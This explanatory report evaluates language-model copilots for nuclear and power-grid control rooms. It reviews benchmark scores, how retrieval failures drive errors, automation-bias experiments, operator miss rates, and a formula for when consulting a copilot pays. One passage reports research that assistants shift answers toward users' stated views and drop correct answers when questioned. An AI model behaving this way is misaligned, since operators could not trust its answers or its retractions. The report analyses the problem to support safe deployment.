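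In *NuclearQAv2*, Yuchi, Kucer and colleagues (2026) at Los Alamos National Laboratory tested nine models, some older and some newer, on the same 1,239 questions based on a nuclear engineering textbook, without retrieval. GPT-4o, the model in the Texas trial, got 72.5% right, and the much newer GPT-5.4 got 78.9%. The share of wrong answers fell by less than a quarter, from 27.5% to 21.1%. The model gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI lets anyone download, scored highest, at 79.2%. OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.4, so these figures may understate what the best models can do.

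The scores may also understate what the tested models could do. The sample prompts ask for a bare answer with no explanation, and models often do better at calculations when they can write out the steps. Four of the nine models scored between 78.4% and 79.2%, a suspiciously narrow range for such different models. An older language model wrote some of the questions and answers. People checked them, but a few of the remaining apparent errors may be faults in the answer key.

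In another way, the scoring is too generous for a control room. Yuchi and colleagues accept a numerical answer within 15% of the correct one, which is sensible for a long calculation with rounded constants. For Farley's containment, that tolerance would allow any answer from 46 to 62 psig, including the wrong answer of 55. A test of plant limits has to require the exact number.

Neither test covers what would be a copilot's main task, finding facts in a particular plant's documents. The NRC exam leaves out technical specifications and emergency procedures, and the textbook questions aren't about any one plant. A high score would show that a model can follow the engineering behind a procedure, but not that it would find the right one.

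### MIRACLE and the tests for power grids

Another INL project, MIRACLE (Machine Intelligence for Review and Analysis of Condition Logs and Entries), works more directly with nuclear records. It now includes small language models that find and summarise documents in the NRC's public database. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)* (Boring, Spielman and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison of two versions. In one, the nuclear training replaced the model's general knowledge. In the other, developers kept the general knowledge and added nuclear knowledge in a small set of extra parameters.

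The paper gives no accuracy figures for either version, but it reports that a model could score well on standard automatic measures and still have shortcomings when people used it. One common automatic method compares the meaning of two answers and would rate "55 psig" and "54 psig" as almost identical. Boring and colleagues recommend that experts check the answers wherever a mistake could affect safety, partly to catch "invisible failures", in which a plausible answer hides the model's lack of knowledge.

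For power grids, the most impressive result comes from a narrow test. GridCoPilot, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, answers questions about heatwaves and cold spells that threaten the grid. It turns each question into SQL, the standard language for database queries, and ordinary software then retrieves the data. Chaturvedi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *GridCoPilot for Thermal Events*, report that all 64 test queries were correct. These queries repeated two patterns, one of which was finding the worst event in a region, across 16 regions and two types of weather. The test shows that the software handles those two patterns reliably, but it is little evidence of how well the software would handle the many ways operators might phrase a question. Chaturvedi and colleagues call for further work on varied wording, and also report that the model's output was sometimes cut off.

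An advantage of SQL is that an engineer can read the query and see exactly what the system requested from the database. But a correct query can still answer a different question from the one the operator meant. "The worst heatwave" could mean the hottest, the longest or the one that put most strain on the grid, so a copilot should state which meaning it used.

EPRI has built a broader benchmark for the electricity industry, with questions that experts wrote and reviewed across 35 subject areas, according to EPRI Journal. The American Nuclear Society's *Atomic Canyon partners with INL on AI benchmarks* reports a plan for an open nuclear benchmark with public data and scoring software. Anyone could then repeat the test when a new model comes out, which matters because some of the evidence is already two model generations old.

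| Study | Model or system | Questions | Who or what scored the answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mapes and colleagues, July 2025 | Phi-3-small (2024) with retrieval | One success and five chosen failures, from one plant's documents | One subject expert | No error rate |
| Lim and colleagues, July 2025 | GPT-4o (2024) with live data and forecasts | One documented scenario on a test rig | The developers | No error rate |
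| Chaturvedi and colleagues, May 2026 | GridCoPilot | 64 database queries from two patterns | The developers | 100% |
| Yuchi and colleagues, June 2026 | GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 without retrieval | 1,239 textbook questions | Software, with a language model for short written answers | 72.5% and 78.9% |
| Hwang and colleagues, July 2026 | Gemma 4 31B, alone and after training with retrieval | 697 NRC exam questions | Software, using the official answers | 51.9% and 79.8% |
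| Boring and colleagues, July 2026 | Versions of MIRACLE | General and nuclear questions | Software and people | No figures published |

### Why a better model can't make up for a poor search

A copilot's overall accuracy depends on how often the search finds the right passage and on what the model does in either case:

correct share = P(found) × P(right if found) + P(not found) × P(right if not found)

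P stands for probability, and "found" means that the prompt contains everything needed to answer, from the right unit and the current revision. As an illustration, suppose the search finds the passage for 92% of questions. The model answers correctly 96% of the time when it has the passage and 20% of the time when it doesn't:

0.92 × 0.96 + 0.08 × 0.20 = 0.883 + 0.016 = 0.90

In 1,000 questions, about 101 answers would be wrong, 37 from the 920 questions for which the search succeeded and 64 from the 80 for which it failed. The search would fail on 8% of the questions, but those questions would account for almost two-thirds of the wrong answers.

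The effect of improving each part separately looks like this:

| Change | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.9% | 10.1% | 0% |
| The model never misreads a passage it has | 93.6% | 6.4% | 0% |
| The search finds 98% of passages instead of 92% | 94.5% | 5.5% | 0% |
| The model declines whenever the passage is missing | 88.3% | 3.7% | 8.0% |

A model that read every retrieved passage perfectly would still give 64 wrong answers in 1,000, because the passages it needed for those questions never reached it. More general knowledge wouldn't help much if the question concerns a setpoint that exists only in the plant's own files. Perfect abstention would remove more wrong answers than either of the other improvements, and would lose only 16 correct answers in 1,000, which were lucky guesses or facts from training. In practice, a cautious model would also decline some questions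 for which it had the right passage.

A better model can still raise P(found) by improving the search. It could rewrite a badly worded question, or detect that the retrieved pages concern the wrong unit and request another search. But this works only if the right document is in the collection and correctly labeled.

Exam results can give a false impression of a plant copilot. In the NRC exam, Gemma got 52% right with no documents, because many of the answers are general engineering knowledge and it could guess among four options. Putting 0.52 in place of 0.20 in the formula raises overall accuracy from 90% to 92.5%, even though search and reading ability are unchanged. Without documents, the chance of correctly giving the trip setpoint of one particular pump is probably much closer to zero. Developers should therefore report accuracy separately for general questions and for questions about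 the plant.

Questions that need several passages are harder still. If an answer requires both a procedure step and a caution from another page, and the search finds each one 92% of the time, it will find both only about 85% of the time, assuming the two results are independent. In the remaining cases, the copilot may have the step without the caution. Its answer would then match the page it cites but omit the caution, and an operator who checked the citation would find nothing wrong.

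## Do operators notice when the copilot is wrong?

A wrong answer does harm only if someone relies on it. An operator who opens the current alarm response sheet and finds a different limit there can discard the copilot's number, and the mistake has cost a minute or two. The miss rate, written m, is the share of wrong answers that operators fail to catch before relying on them. Suppose a copilot gives 100 answers, 10 of them are wrong, and m is 0.3:

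100 × 0.10 × 0.3 = 3

The operators catch seven of the wrong answers and rely on the other three, a miss rate (m) of 0.3. This rate matters as much here as the copilot's error rate. If a better model gave only five wrong answers and operators checked as carefully as before, they would rely on 1.5 of them. If they trusted the better model more and m doubled to 0.6, they would again rely on three.

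One reason people miss errors is automation bias, the tendency to give an automated aid's output more weight than the other available evidence warrants. It can lead them to act on wrong advice (a commission error), for example by draining a sound tank because the copilot diagnosed a leak. It can also lead them to overlook a problem because the aid didn't mention it (an omission error), as a reviewer at CAISO would by skipping a faulty outage request that Genie had failed to flag. Omission errors are harder to catch because there is no false statement to check.

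### No direct measurement

Nobody appears to have published data on how often control-room operators miss a language-model copilot's errors, though companies may have measured this privately during their pilots. Facilities for a good trial exist. Idaho National Laboratory has a full-scale simulated control room, and researchers at Halden in Norway have studied nuclear operators in simulators for decades.

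Lee and colleagues also used a simulator in their Korean experiments, but they measured what the agent could do, for example with an abnormal boron concentration. Their results provide little evidence about whether an operator would notice the agent's mistakes. The best evidence for that comes from people using other kinds of aid.

### A fault-finding aid that failed once

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, measured something close to m. They trained 56 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, which keeps oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within limits. When an alarm came on, the student had to identify which of nine possible malfunctions, such as a blocked valve or a faulty sensor, had caused it and send the right repair order. Each instrument reading stayed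 hidden until the student clicked on it, and then appeared for ten seconds, so the researchers could log exactly which readings each student had checked.

A quarter of the students worked without help. The others had one of three versions of an aid. The researchers warned them that it was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. In the main session, the aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then misdiagnosed the next one.

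| What the aid did | Nearest kind of copilot help | Students who got the last fault wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no aid) | None | 1 of 14 |
| Gave a diagnosis | Explaining live data | 6 of 14 |
| Gave a diagnosis and a list of actions | Recommending an action | 7 of 14 |
| Gave both, then carried out the actions once the student confirmed | Acting | 5 of 14 |

Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis. With so few people, the true rate could plausibly be from about 29% to 58%. Manzey and colleagues report that two earlier experiments with a similar task gave rates of 21% and 75%, so no single rate can be applied to a control room. But nearly all the students without an aid solved the same fault, so the wrong diagnosis caused most of the errors.

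Of the 18 students who missed the mistake, 11 had opened every reading they needed, and those readings clearly contradicted the diagnosis. The other seven had not made the necessary checks. Students who caught the mistake spent longer on each reading once the numbers failed to fit, while those who missed it spent no longer than they had when the aid was right. Manzey and colleagues compare this to "looking-but-not-seeing", in which a person looks at the evidence without paying attention to it.

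In a follow-up with 88 more students, they this time stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and asked what the student had just read. The answers suggested three ways a student could make a commission error: leaving some readings unopened, opening them without taking them in, or taking them in and following the aid anyway.

An operator can open the page a copilot cites and still miss the error. To catch it, the operator has to compare the limit on the page with the copilot's answer, and after many correct answers that step easily becomes automatic. A log of clicked citations would therefore overstate how much checking operators did.

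The aid also had real benefits. When it was right, students identified almost every fault correctly, compared with about 91% for the group without one, and they did it faster. These figures allow a rough estimate of how unreliable an aid can be before it does more harm than good. If e is the share of wrong diagnoses, and students miss 43% of them, the aid and no aid give equal accuracy when:

1 − 0.43e = 0.91, so e = 0.21

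By this estimate, the aid improves overall accuracy as long as fewer than about one in five of its diagnoses are wrong. The estimate treats all mistakes as equally serious, and people would probably check more if the aid failed that often. Still, automation bias alone is not a good reason to reject an accurate aid. Which answers are wrong matters more to a plant, because the harm from one missed trip limit can outweigh many small time savings.

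The experiment's results apply only partly to control rooms. Licensed operators know their plant far better than these students knew the capsule, and they work in crews. But the students had just finished their training, knew that researchers were watching, and had received an explicit warning. An operator on a quiet night shift, several months after the copilot's last noticeable mistake, may well check less than the students did.

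### The formaldehyde plant

A larger experiment in Italy came closer to a real control room. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, describe how 92 volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, ran a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. The researchers divided them into four equal groups, and each group after the first had one more form of support:

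1. Alarms in no order of importance, and procedures on paper.
2. Alarms sorted by importance, and procedures on paper.
3. Sorted alarms, and procedures on the screen.
4. Sorted alarms, procedures on the screen, and an AI aid.

The aid combined a probability model of the plant with a program that suggested exact settings, and used no language model. It detected a fault early, then displayed the likely consequences and a shortened procedure suited to the plant's current state. A copilot that recommends actions would show an operator much the same information, although the aid's wording was brief and fixed.

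Each volunteer dealt with three faults. Two affected the pressure in the methanol tank, and volunteers with the AI aid recovered from these significantly faster than those with only the on-screen procedures. Amazu and colleagues also rate the aided group's "overall performance" higher, but for these two faults they define it by recovery time, so the higher rating largely reflects the same faster recovery.

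The third fault was harder. The cooling failed, many alarms went off, and the volunteers had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes until a field operator could fix the problem. The aid made no significant difference to their performance. The only clear change was that people with the aid acknowledged more alarms. The aid did not significantly change how many people failed in any of the three scenarios.

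Sorting the alarms, a much simpler measure, did seem to reduce failures during the flood. That result should also be treated with some caution, because Amazu and colleagues ran 31 statistical tests to compare the first two groups, and at the usual 5% level one or two would look significant by chance.

*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compares the third and fourth groups and reports a less favourable result, with better overall performance without the aid. The difference may arise because this analysis averages the three faults together, including the flood. The paper is also inconsistent about situational awareness, which means knowing what the plant is doing and what it will probably do next. Its summary says the aid improved awareness, but its detailed results show lower awareness in the group with the aid.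 If the detailed results are right, the aid made people faster but less able to tell when its advice didn't fit the plant.

Neither analysis provides a miss rate, because the researchers never made the aid wrong on purpose. Abbas and colleagues assume the aid's suggested settings were the best possible and measure how far each person departed from them. Someone who rightly rejected a bad suggestion would therefore have scored worse than someone who accepted it.

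According to observers' notes in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024), some volunteers failed to notice the aid's suggestions at first, and others skipped crucial steps while following them. Many preferred the ordinary procedures. Some turned to the aid only when they realised they had no time to work through a procedure properly. That is a sensible way to save time, but it means they relied on the aid most when they had little time to check it.

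During the alarm flood, a supervisor told the volunteers to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but they all kept responding to other alarms as well. Operators could do the same when a copilot correctly picks out the most important alarm, since the other alarms are still on the screen.

### Nurses with a wrong prediction

Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a much larger experiment in which the aid was sometimes badly wrong. Morey, Rayo and Woods asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to judge which patients were heading for an emergency. Each person reviewed on-screen vital signs and laboratory results for ten cases and rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. In some conditions, an algorithm added a predicted chance of an emergency, marked the relevant data, or did both.

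Accurate predictions improved performance by 50 to 60%, while the most inaccurate ones made it worse by more than 100%. Performance was better when people showed more concern for emergency patients and less for the others. Suppose a nurse without help rates their concern at an average of 7 for emergencies and 3 for other patients, a gap of 4 points. If misleading predictions change those averages to 4 and 5, the gap becomes −1, a fall of 125%. A loss above 100% presumably means that people had begun to worry more about the other patients than about the emergencies.

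Marking the relevant data hardly helped, even when the data contradicted the prediction. Rayo told the university that the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away". A copilot's answer often has the same position on the screen, with a short conclusion at the top and the evidence in smaller type underneath.

The size of this experiment makes it strong evidence that a wrong answer can lead people to disregard good evidence in plain view, but it is weaker evidence of how often that would happen in a control room. The 50 to 60% gain and the loss of over 100% come from opposite extremes of the algorithm's accuracy, so they don't describe typical use. Most participants were still in training, and they worked alone on a short series of cases. They also had no approved document to settle the question, whereas an operator who doubts a trip limit can look it up.

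### Licensed operators with false instruments

*Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant* (Adams, 2019) describes a study at Idaho National Laboratory in which two licensed nuclear operators, with 60 years of combined experience, worked through ten simulated scenarios over three days. In some scenarios, the researchers falsified the displays, as an attacker might.

The operators kept the plant safe, but the simulator's logs showed that in some cases the plant's automatic systems had intervened before they did. Eye tracking showed that the operators had looked near the false displays, but that doesn't mean they recognised them as false. People can look straight at contradictory evidence and miss it, as the students with the life-support system did.

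Adams also concludes that an operator's main job is to keep the plant safe by following procedures, rather than to diagnose faults. This gives some protection against a wrong diagnosis from the copilot, because a crew that follows symptom-based procedures can respond correctly even if the copilot identifies the wrong valve as the cause. The protection is weaker if the copilot brings up the wrong procedure, because the crew may then carry out the wrong steps. Adams planned to test that next by misleading operators into choosing the wrong procedure.

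Two people are far too few to estimate a miss rate. False instrument readings also differ from false advice, because operators expect to act on their instruments but have no obligation to believe a copilot. However, the study comes close to testing omission errors, because a display that falsely shows normal conditions doesn't prompt the operator to investigate, much like a copilot that leaves out a problem.

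### Does more automation make failures worse?

A copilot that recommends actions may be more dangerous than one that only explains. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. More automation generally improved performance while the automation worked and worsened it when the automation failed. Some researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The harm was most likely to appear when automation went from analysing information to selecting an action, which for a copilot means going from explaining live data to recommending what to do.

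Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment in which Sarter and Schroeder gave pilots an aid for flying in icing conditions. One version reported whether the ice was on the wings or the tail, and another also recommended a response. With either version, pilots performed better than they did without an aid when it was right, and worse when it was wrong. Errors hurt performance more in the version that recommended a response, and pilots followed its wrong recommendations even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted them.

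Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) dispute that this pattern holds in real control rooms. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, they report that they did not find the predicted trade-off when they tested licensed operators in a full-scope nuclear simulator, which reproduces the whole control room and the plant behind it. This is possibly because most earlier experiments used simple tasks and people with a few hours of training. Licensed operators have procedures, several independent instruments and colleagues who may object, so they lose less of what they rely on when an aid fails.

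This is the more relevant setting, so the result should count for a good deal. But researchers can recruit only a limited number of licensed crews for simulator studies, so they can miss a moderate effect. Finding no trade-off in one experiment doesn't show that none exists. The automation in that experiment also wasn't a language model, so it didn't produce fluent explanations of its own mistakes.

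Manzey and colleagues' results partly support both sides. The most automated aid led to no more commission errors than the others, but with only 14 students in each group, a standard test could have detected a difference only if it were about 5 against 12 or larger. Students with the most automated aid did send the correct repair order faster, in an average of 21 seconds compared with 28 for the other two versions, although all three gave the same diagnosis. The most complex faults could be confirmed only by trying out a control action, and these students were also more likely to skip that test.

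People sometimes spend longer checking an aid when it is more automated. In an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, which Manzey and colleagues also describe, this happened with an aid that would act by itself unless people vetoed it. They had a fixed interval for the veto, so they gained nothing by confirming quickly. In the later experiment, a quick confirmation finished the job sooner. How long people check may therefore depend as much on what they gain by hurrying as on how automated the aid is.

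In the life-support experiment, a diagnosis with no recommended action still misled six of 14 students, so the dispute matters less than it might seem for the choice between explaining and recommending. Keeping a copilot from recommending actions may reduce the harm from its mistakes, but a designer can't assume that operators will catch a wrong explanation.

### What language adds

The aids in these experiments displayed a short diagnosis, a setting or a coloured bar. A copilot writes sentences, and the wording can affect whether people believe the answer.

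In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed people a model's answers to test questions, with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People generally overestimated the answers' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate.

The experiments separate two problems. One is the calibration gap, the difference between how confident readers are and how often the answers are right. If readers are 85% confident on average but only 65% of the answers are correct, they are overconfident by 20 percentage points. The other is poor discrimination, which means readers are about as confident in wrong answers as in right ones. A common measure of discrimination is how often a reader is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly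 chosen wrong one. A reader who can't tell them apart will score 50%.

Discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, matters more for the miss rate than calibration does. A warning that "this assistant makes mistakes" may improve calibration by lowering an operator's confidence in everything the copilot writes, but it doesn't help the operator find the mistakes. Steyvers and colleagues changed the wording of the model's explanations to match its internal confidence, which narrowed the calibration gap and improved discrimination. This works only to the extent that the model's confidence indicates whether its answer is right. A copilot that has retrieved an obsolete alarm sheet could be very confident in an outdated limit because the sheet in its prompt states it clearly.

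Their participants were answering general test questions, often on subjects they knew little about. Operators know their own plant and can look things up, so they should be harder to mislead about a familiar pump. But when they ask about a rare procedure or a machine they seldom use, they will be in much the same position as those participants, and a copilot is most attractive for such questions.

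Long answers also use up time. At about 240 words a minute, a 200-word explanation takes 50 seconds to read, while finding one limit on an open alarm response sheet might take ten. In an upset, reading the copilot's explanation could use up the time the operator had to check it.

Explanations made people more confident in one study, while the marked data had little influence on the nurses in another. The models' explanations gave written reasons for the answer, whereas the nurses had to work out from the marked data that the prediction was wrong. People probably accept a supporting argument with little effort but have to stop and think to notice a contradiction. If so, a copilot's written explanation is a poor safeguard, because it will usually support whatever answer the copilot has given.

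Language models can also be too ready to agree with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that several leading assistants tended to shift their answers towards views the user had expressed, and often gave up a correct answer when the user questioned it. Those models are now old, and developers have since worked on the problem, so the size of the effect in a current copilot is uncertain.

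In a control room, this tendency would weaken two natural ways of checking. An operator who already suspects a leak may ask the copilot whether the falling tank level means a leak. If the copilot agrees partly because of how the operator asked, the operator may count their own guess as a second opinion. An operator who doubts an answer may also ask, "Are you sure?" A copilot that backs down under any challenge will retract right answers as well as wrong ones, so the retraction does little to help the operator decide which number to use.

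### Trust after good and bad answers

Manzey and colleagues describe two feedback loops through which experience changes trust. Each correct answer makes a person slightly more trusting and slightly less inclined to check. Because the aid is usually right, skipping a check usually has no bad result, which encourages the person to skip the next one. A failure has the opposite effect, and a much stronger one. In their second experiment, failures affected people more than a run of good performance did.

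Over the three sessions with a reliable aid, the students cut back their checking in a fairly reasonable way. They looked at fewer of the readings that were merely useful but still opened about 93% of those they strictly needed. Checking fell off mainly where it took the most effort, from nearly 98% for the simplest faults to 91% for the most complex. Operators might likewise keep checking a single limit, which takes one click, but become less careful with answers that draw on several documents. Those answers are also more likely to contain an error.

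Operators who lose trust in an aid may also miss correct advice. Some volunteers at the formaldehyde plant tried to follow the AI aid and the on-screen procedure together, became confused, and concluded that the two conflicted. Amazu and colleagues observed that these volunteers then stopped using the aid. The aid's steps were a shortened form of the procedure, so often there was no real conflict. Operators could likewise stop using a copilot that paraphrases an alarm response sheet correctly but doesn't match the approved wording.

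General distrust is an inefficient way to avoid errors. Suppose an operator, after a bad experience, ignores 40% of the copilot's answers but can't tell which ones are wrong. If 10 of 100 answers are wrong, the operator ignores, on average, 4 wrong answers and 36 right ones, and still accepts 6 wrong ones. Ignoring a right answer wastes only a few minutes in a routine search, but in an emergency it could mean missing a valid warning. The operator would do much better with some sign of which answers to doubt, such as a missing revision number or an old reading.

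Seeing the copilot fail during training may lead operators to check it more carefully. Manzey and colleagues report that, in earlier experiments, people who had seen the aid fail during practice checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only heard that it might. The effect probably fades as the aid gives more correct answers, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to measure how quickly.

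### Losing the skill to check

People who let a machine do part of their work may lose the ability to do it themselves. The life-support experiment tested this by taking the aid away for the final session. Students who had received only diagnoses or recommendations controlled the oxygen level better by hand than they had at the start, because they had kept practising. Students whose aid had carried out the actions for them did slightly worse. The ability to diagnose faults had not measurably declined in any group.

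This is one of the better arguments for read-only access, because an operator who still makes every adjustment by hand stays in practice. But the students had used the aid for only two hours, and an operator may use a copilot for years. The skills most at risk with a read-only copilot are also different: remembering which procedure covers a problem, finding it without help, and recognising when a number is implausible.

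The experienced grid operator who could estimate a load of roughly 140% without a computer would probably suspect a mistake if a copilot reported 104%. A newcomer who has always asked the copilot may have no estimate to compare with its answer. If operators lost the ability to estimate, the miss rate would rise, but nobody would notice while the copilot's answers were right. No one has yet measured whether language-model copilots have this effect. A good copilot might also teach newcomers faster than manuals do. A trial would have to follow operators for months and test them at intervals with the copilot switched off.

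### Why a second reader is not an independent check

Control-room crews already rely on second checks, which could greatly reduce the number of wrong answers missed if operators made mistakes independently. If two operators each missed 30% of wrong answers, both would then miss only 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%.

Their mistakes do have something to do with each other, because both people are reading the same text. Some wrong answers look wrong to nearly everybody, and others look right to nearly everybody. Suppose that five of the 10 wrong answers are obvious, so that each reader misses only 5% of them, and five are subtle, so that each reader misses 55%. Each reader's overall miss rate is still 30%. The number that gets past both is:

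5 × 0.05² + 5 × 0.55² = 0.01 + 1.51 ≈ 1.5

This is well above the 0.9 that simple multiplication gives, even if the two readers never confer. Almost all the remaining wrong answers are subtle. Adding more readers would keep removing obvious errors, which are not the main danger.

In practice, the second reader usually knows that the first accepted the answer. That makes the answer seem more credible, and an operator may hesitate to contradict a senior colleague. If the second reader accepts 90% of the wrong answers that the first accepted, 2.7 of the original three still get through. The second check catches very few errors, but it will probably make the crew feel more certain.

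The second person can't find some errors, such as pump B's obsolete limit, by rereading the answer, so they have to check the controlled document. Checking it before seeing the copilot's answer would probably help, because the 11 students who looked at all the right readings and still made the wrong repair already had a diagnosis in mind when they looked.

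## Which questions should a copilot answer, and when?

A copilot that gets one answer in ten wrong may be useful for finding a manual but dangerous for choosing which valve to shut. The difference depends mostly on how quickly the operator can check the answer, how soon someone has to act, and how serious the consequences of relying on a wrong answer would be.

### Answers an operator can check

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an AI system's explanation improves people's decisions only if it helps them verify the answer. In one of their examples, a program reports that a maze has a way through. A person would have to solve the maze to be sure, but if the program also draws the path, they can see within seconds whether it crosses a wall.

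Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from published experiments. In five, the explanation allowed this kind of check, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three the AI's answer and confidence score had the same effect without any explanation. Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were out, which may have made the pattern look tidier than it is.

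A copilot's answer is easy to check when it quotes a trusted document. An operator who asks for pump B's trip limit can compare the copilot's number with the line in the current alarm response sheet in about ten seconds. Negative answers are much harder to check. If the copilot says that no procedure covers a situation, it has no passage to quote, and its failure to find a procedure doesn't prove that none exists. The operator can confirm the answer only by searching again some other way.

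### Seven uses

| Use | How the operator can check | Time before someone acts | Cost of relying on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document lookup | Read the cited page | Usually minutes or more | Small for most facts, large for a trip limit |
| Shift handover | Compare with the log, ask the outgoing crew | Until the crew leaves | A forgotten problem that surfaces hours later |
| Outage review | Read the request | Hours | A conflict while a line is out of service |
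| Explaining an alarm | Alarm response sheet, redundant instruments | Minutes | Delay or a wrong first action |
| Diagnosing a fault | Second instrument, sample, inspection | Minutes to days | Wrong repair, continuing damage |
| Advising during an upset | Simulation or a colleague, if there is time | Minutes | Equipment damage or a blackout |
| Emergency procedures | The approved text | Seconds to minutes | Possibly a release of radioactive material, or deaths |

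Document lookup is the easiest case because the operator can check the copilot's answer against the source page. This is true even of a trip limit, where a wrong number could destroy a pump, as long as the operator compares the copilot's number with the one on the page.

The copilot should draft the handover summary before the shift ends, and the outgoing operator, who knows what happened, should correct it. The incoming crew wasn't there overnight, so it can't notice if the summary leaves out a valve that someone closed by hand at 3 a.m.

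Outage reviewers have hours to work, and they can read a flagged request in a few minutes. Until someone has measured how many problems the copilot leaves unflagged, using it as an extra reader is safer than using it to shorten the list of requests reviewers read.

A plant can do most of the checking of alarm explanations in advance. *Automating Cause-Effect Specification with Knowledge Graphs and Large Language Models* (2026) describes a small language model that wrote an explanation for each row of a process plant's cause-and-effect table. The model received only the fault, the equipment concerned and the required action. A qualitative review found no invented equipment or faults, although the paper gives no error rate. Engineers could correct and approve such plain-language explanations once, and ordinary software could then display the matching one when an alarm sounds, without a model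 generating any new text.

Diagnosis can't be prepared this way because it depends on the readings at the time. In *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025), a language-model agent monitoring machine condition produced meaningful alarms 75% of the time on one dataset. In 20 further tests, mostly on healthy signals, it raised one false alarm and one redundant alarm. That could be good enough for an engineer who has a week to inspect a bearing, but it is poor support for an operator who has to decide within minutes whether to stop the machine.

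In an emergency, the crew already has an approved text to follow. A copilot could open the right procedure, but if it paraphrased the steps, the crew would have to compare two texts while handling the emergency.

Neubauer and colleagues' review of language models in building operations gives some support for this ordering. No study earned the top grade, "ready-now", which required sustained or repeated use of a tool in real operations under human oversight. Three of the 66 studies were graded "near-term". One extracted information from the mixed documents of 13 real buildings. The other two reported the same trial, in which a language model chose heating and cooling settings in a real office for about seven and a half weeks, with occupants' feedback as a safeguard. All nine studies of fault diagnosis received the lowest grade, "research-only", although six used data from real buildings.

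The office system adjusts equipment, yet it earned a higher grade than systems that only diagnose it. Its job was narrow, and a bad setting makes people uncomfortable, which they soon report. A wrong diagnosis can go unnoticed for much longer. Neubauer and colleagues also point out that a model with nearly perfect scores at naming faults could still give the wrong cause. One reviewer assigned all the grades, so another might have graded some systems differently.

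### When consulting pays

A short calculation brings these properties together. Let p be the chance that the copilot's answer is right, and B the benefit of a right answer, such as the time it saves. Let m be the miss rate, H the harm from relying on a wrong answer, and c the cost of checking, which the operator pays whether the answer is right or wrong. The average gain from consulting the copilot is:

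pB − (1 − p)mH − c

Setting this above zero and solving for p gives the accuracy that the copilot needs:

p > (mH + c) / (B + mH)

Suppose that B = 1, m = 0.3 and c = 0.05. If relying on a wrong answer does five times as much harm as a right answer does good, H = 5 and the threshold is (1.5 + 0.05) / (1 + 1.5) = 0.62. If the harm is 500 times as large as the good, H = 500 and the threshold is (150 + 0.05) / (1 + 150) = 0.994. The copilot could be wrong almost four times in ten in the first case, but only about six times in a thousand in the second.

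If the accuracy is known, the same formula gives the largest harm at which consulting still pays:

H = (pB − c) / (m(1 − p))

If the copilot is 80% accurate, about the best that Hwang and colleagues measured on the reactor operators' fundamentals exam, consulting it is justified only if H is below 12.5. The limit rises to about 49 at 94% accuracy and about 313 at 99%. These limits are only as reliable as the estimate of p, which should come from tests on the same kind of question.

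Better checking can make up for high stakes. With p = 0.99 and H = 500, the average gain is 0.99 − 1.5 − 0.05 = −0.56, so the operator shouldn't consult the copilot. If the operator opens the controlled document every time, c rises to 0.2 but m falls to 0.03, and the gain becomes 0.99 − 0.15 − 0.2 = 0.64. So looking up a trip limit can be reasonable even though a wrong limit is dangerous. A diagnosis with the same stakes may be unacceptable because the operator has no page to check that would lower m with so little effort.

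### What the formula leaves out

The formula compares consulting the copilot with doing nothing, but an operator can usually run an ordinary search of the documents instead. Suppose that search finds the answer 90% of the time and takes 0.1 in effort, for an average gain of 0.8. The copilot now has to beat 0.8 instead of zero, which raises the threshold for H = 5 from 0.62 to (1.5 + 0.05 + 0.8) / 2.5 = 0.94. A copilot that looks clearly worthwhile compared with doing nothing may therefore be worse than a good search engine.

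An experiment in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can happen. Ninety people chose between pairs of cars by comparing cargo space with length. Some used an ordinary search engine, and others used a tool based on GPT-3.5 that replied in sentences. The people using the GPT-3.5 tool were faster, and both groups chose correctly more than 90% of the time on routine pairs. But for one car in the last pair, the tool tended to give the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. On that pair, 47% of the tool's users chose correctly, compared with 93% of those using ordinary search.

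The model is old and the participants weren't operators, but the tool gave a real number for the wrong condition, which is the same kind of mistake as quoting a pump's normal limit during start-up. An average over all five pairs would have hidden much of the damage, because four of them were easy for the tool.

The formula also leaves out delay. Two minutes of checking matter little on a quiet afternoon but matter a lot when the operator has 15 minutes to relieve an overloaded line. One way to include delay is to make c larger during an upset. Once c equals B, the threshold reaches 1 and no accuracy is high enough, because checking uses up everything a right answer would have saved. Neubauer and colleagues report that systems in which a model works through several steps can take seconds to minutes to respond, so waiting for the answer may also use up time the operator needs.

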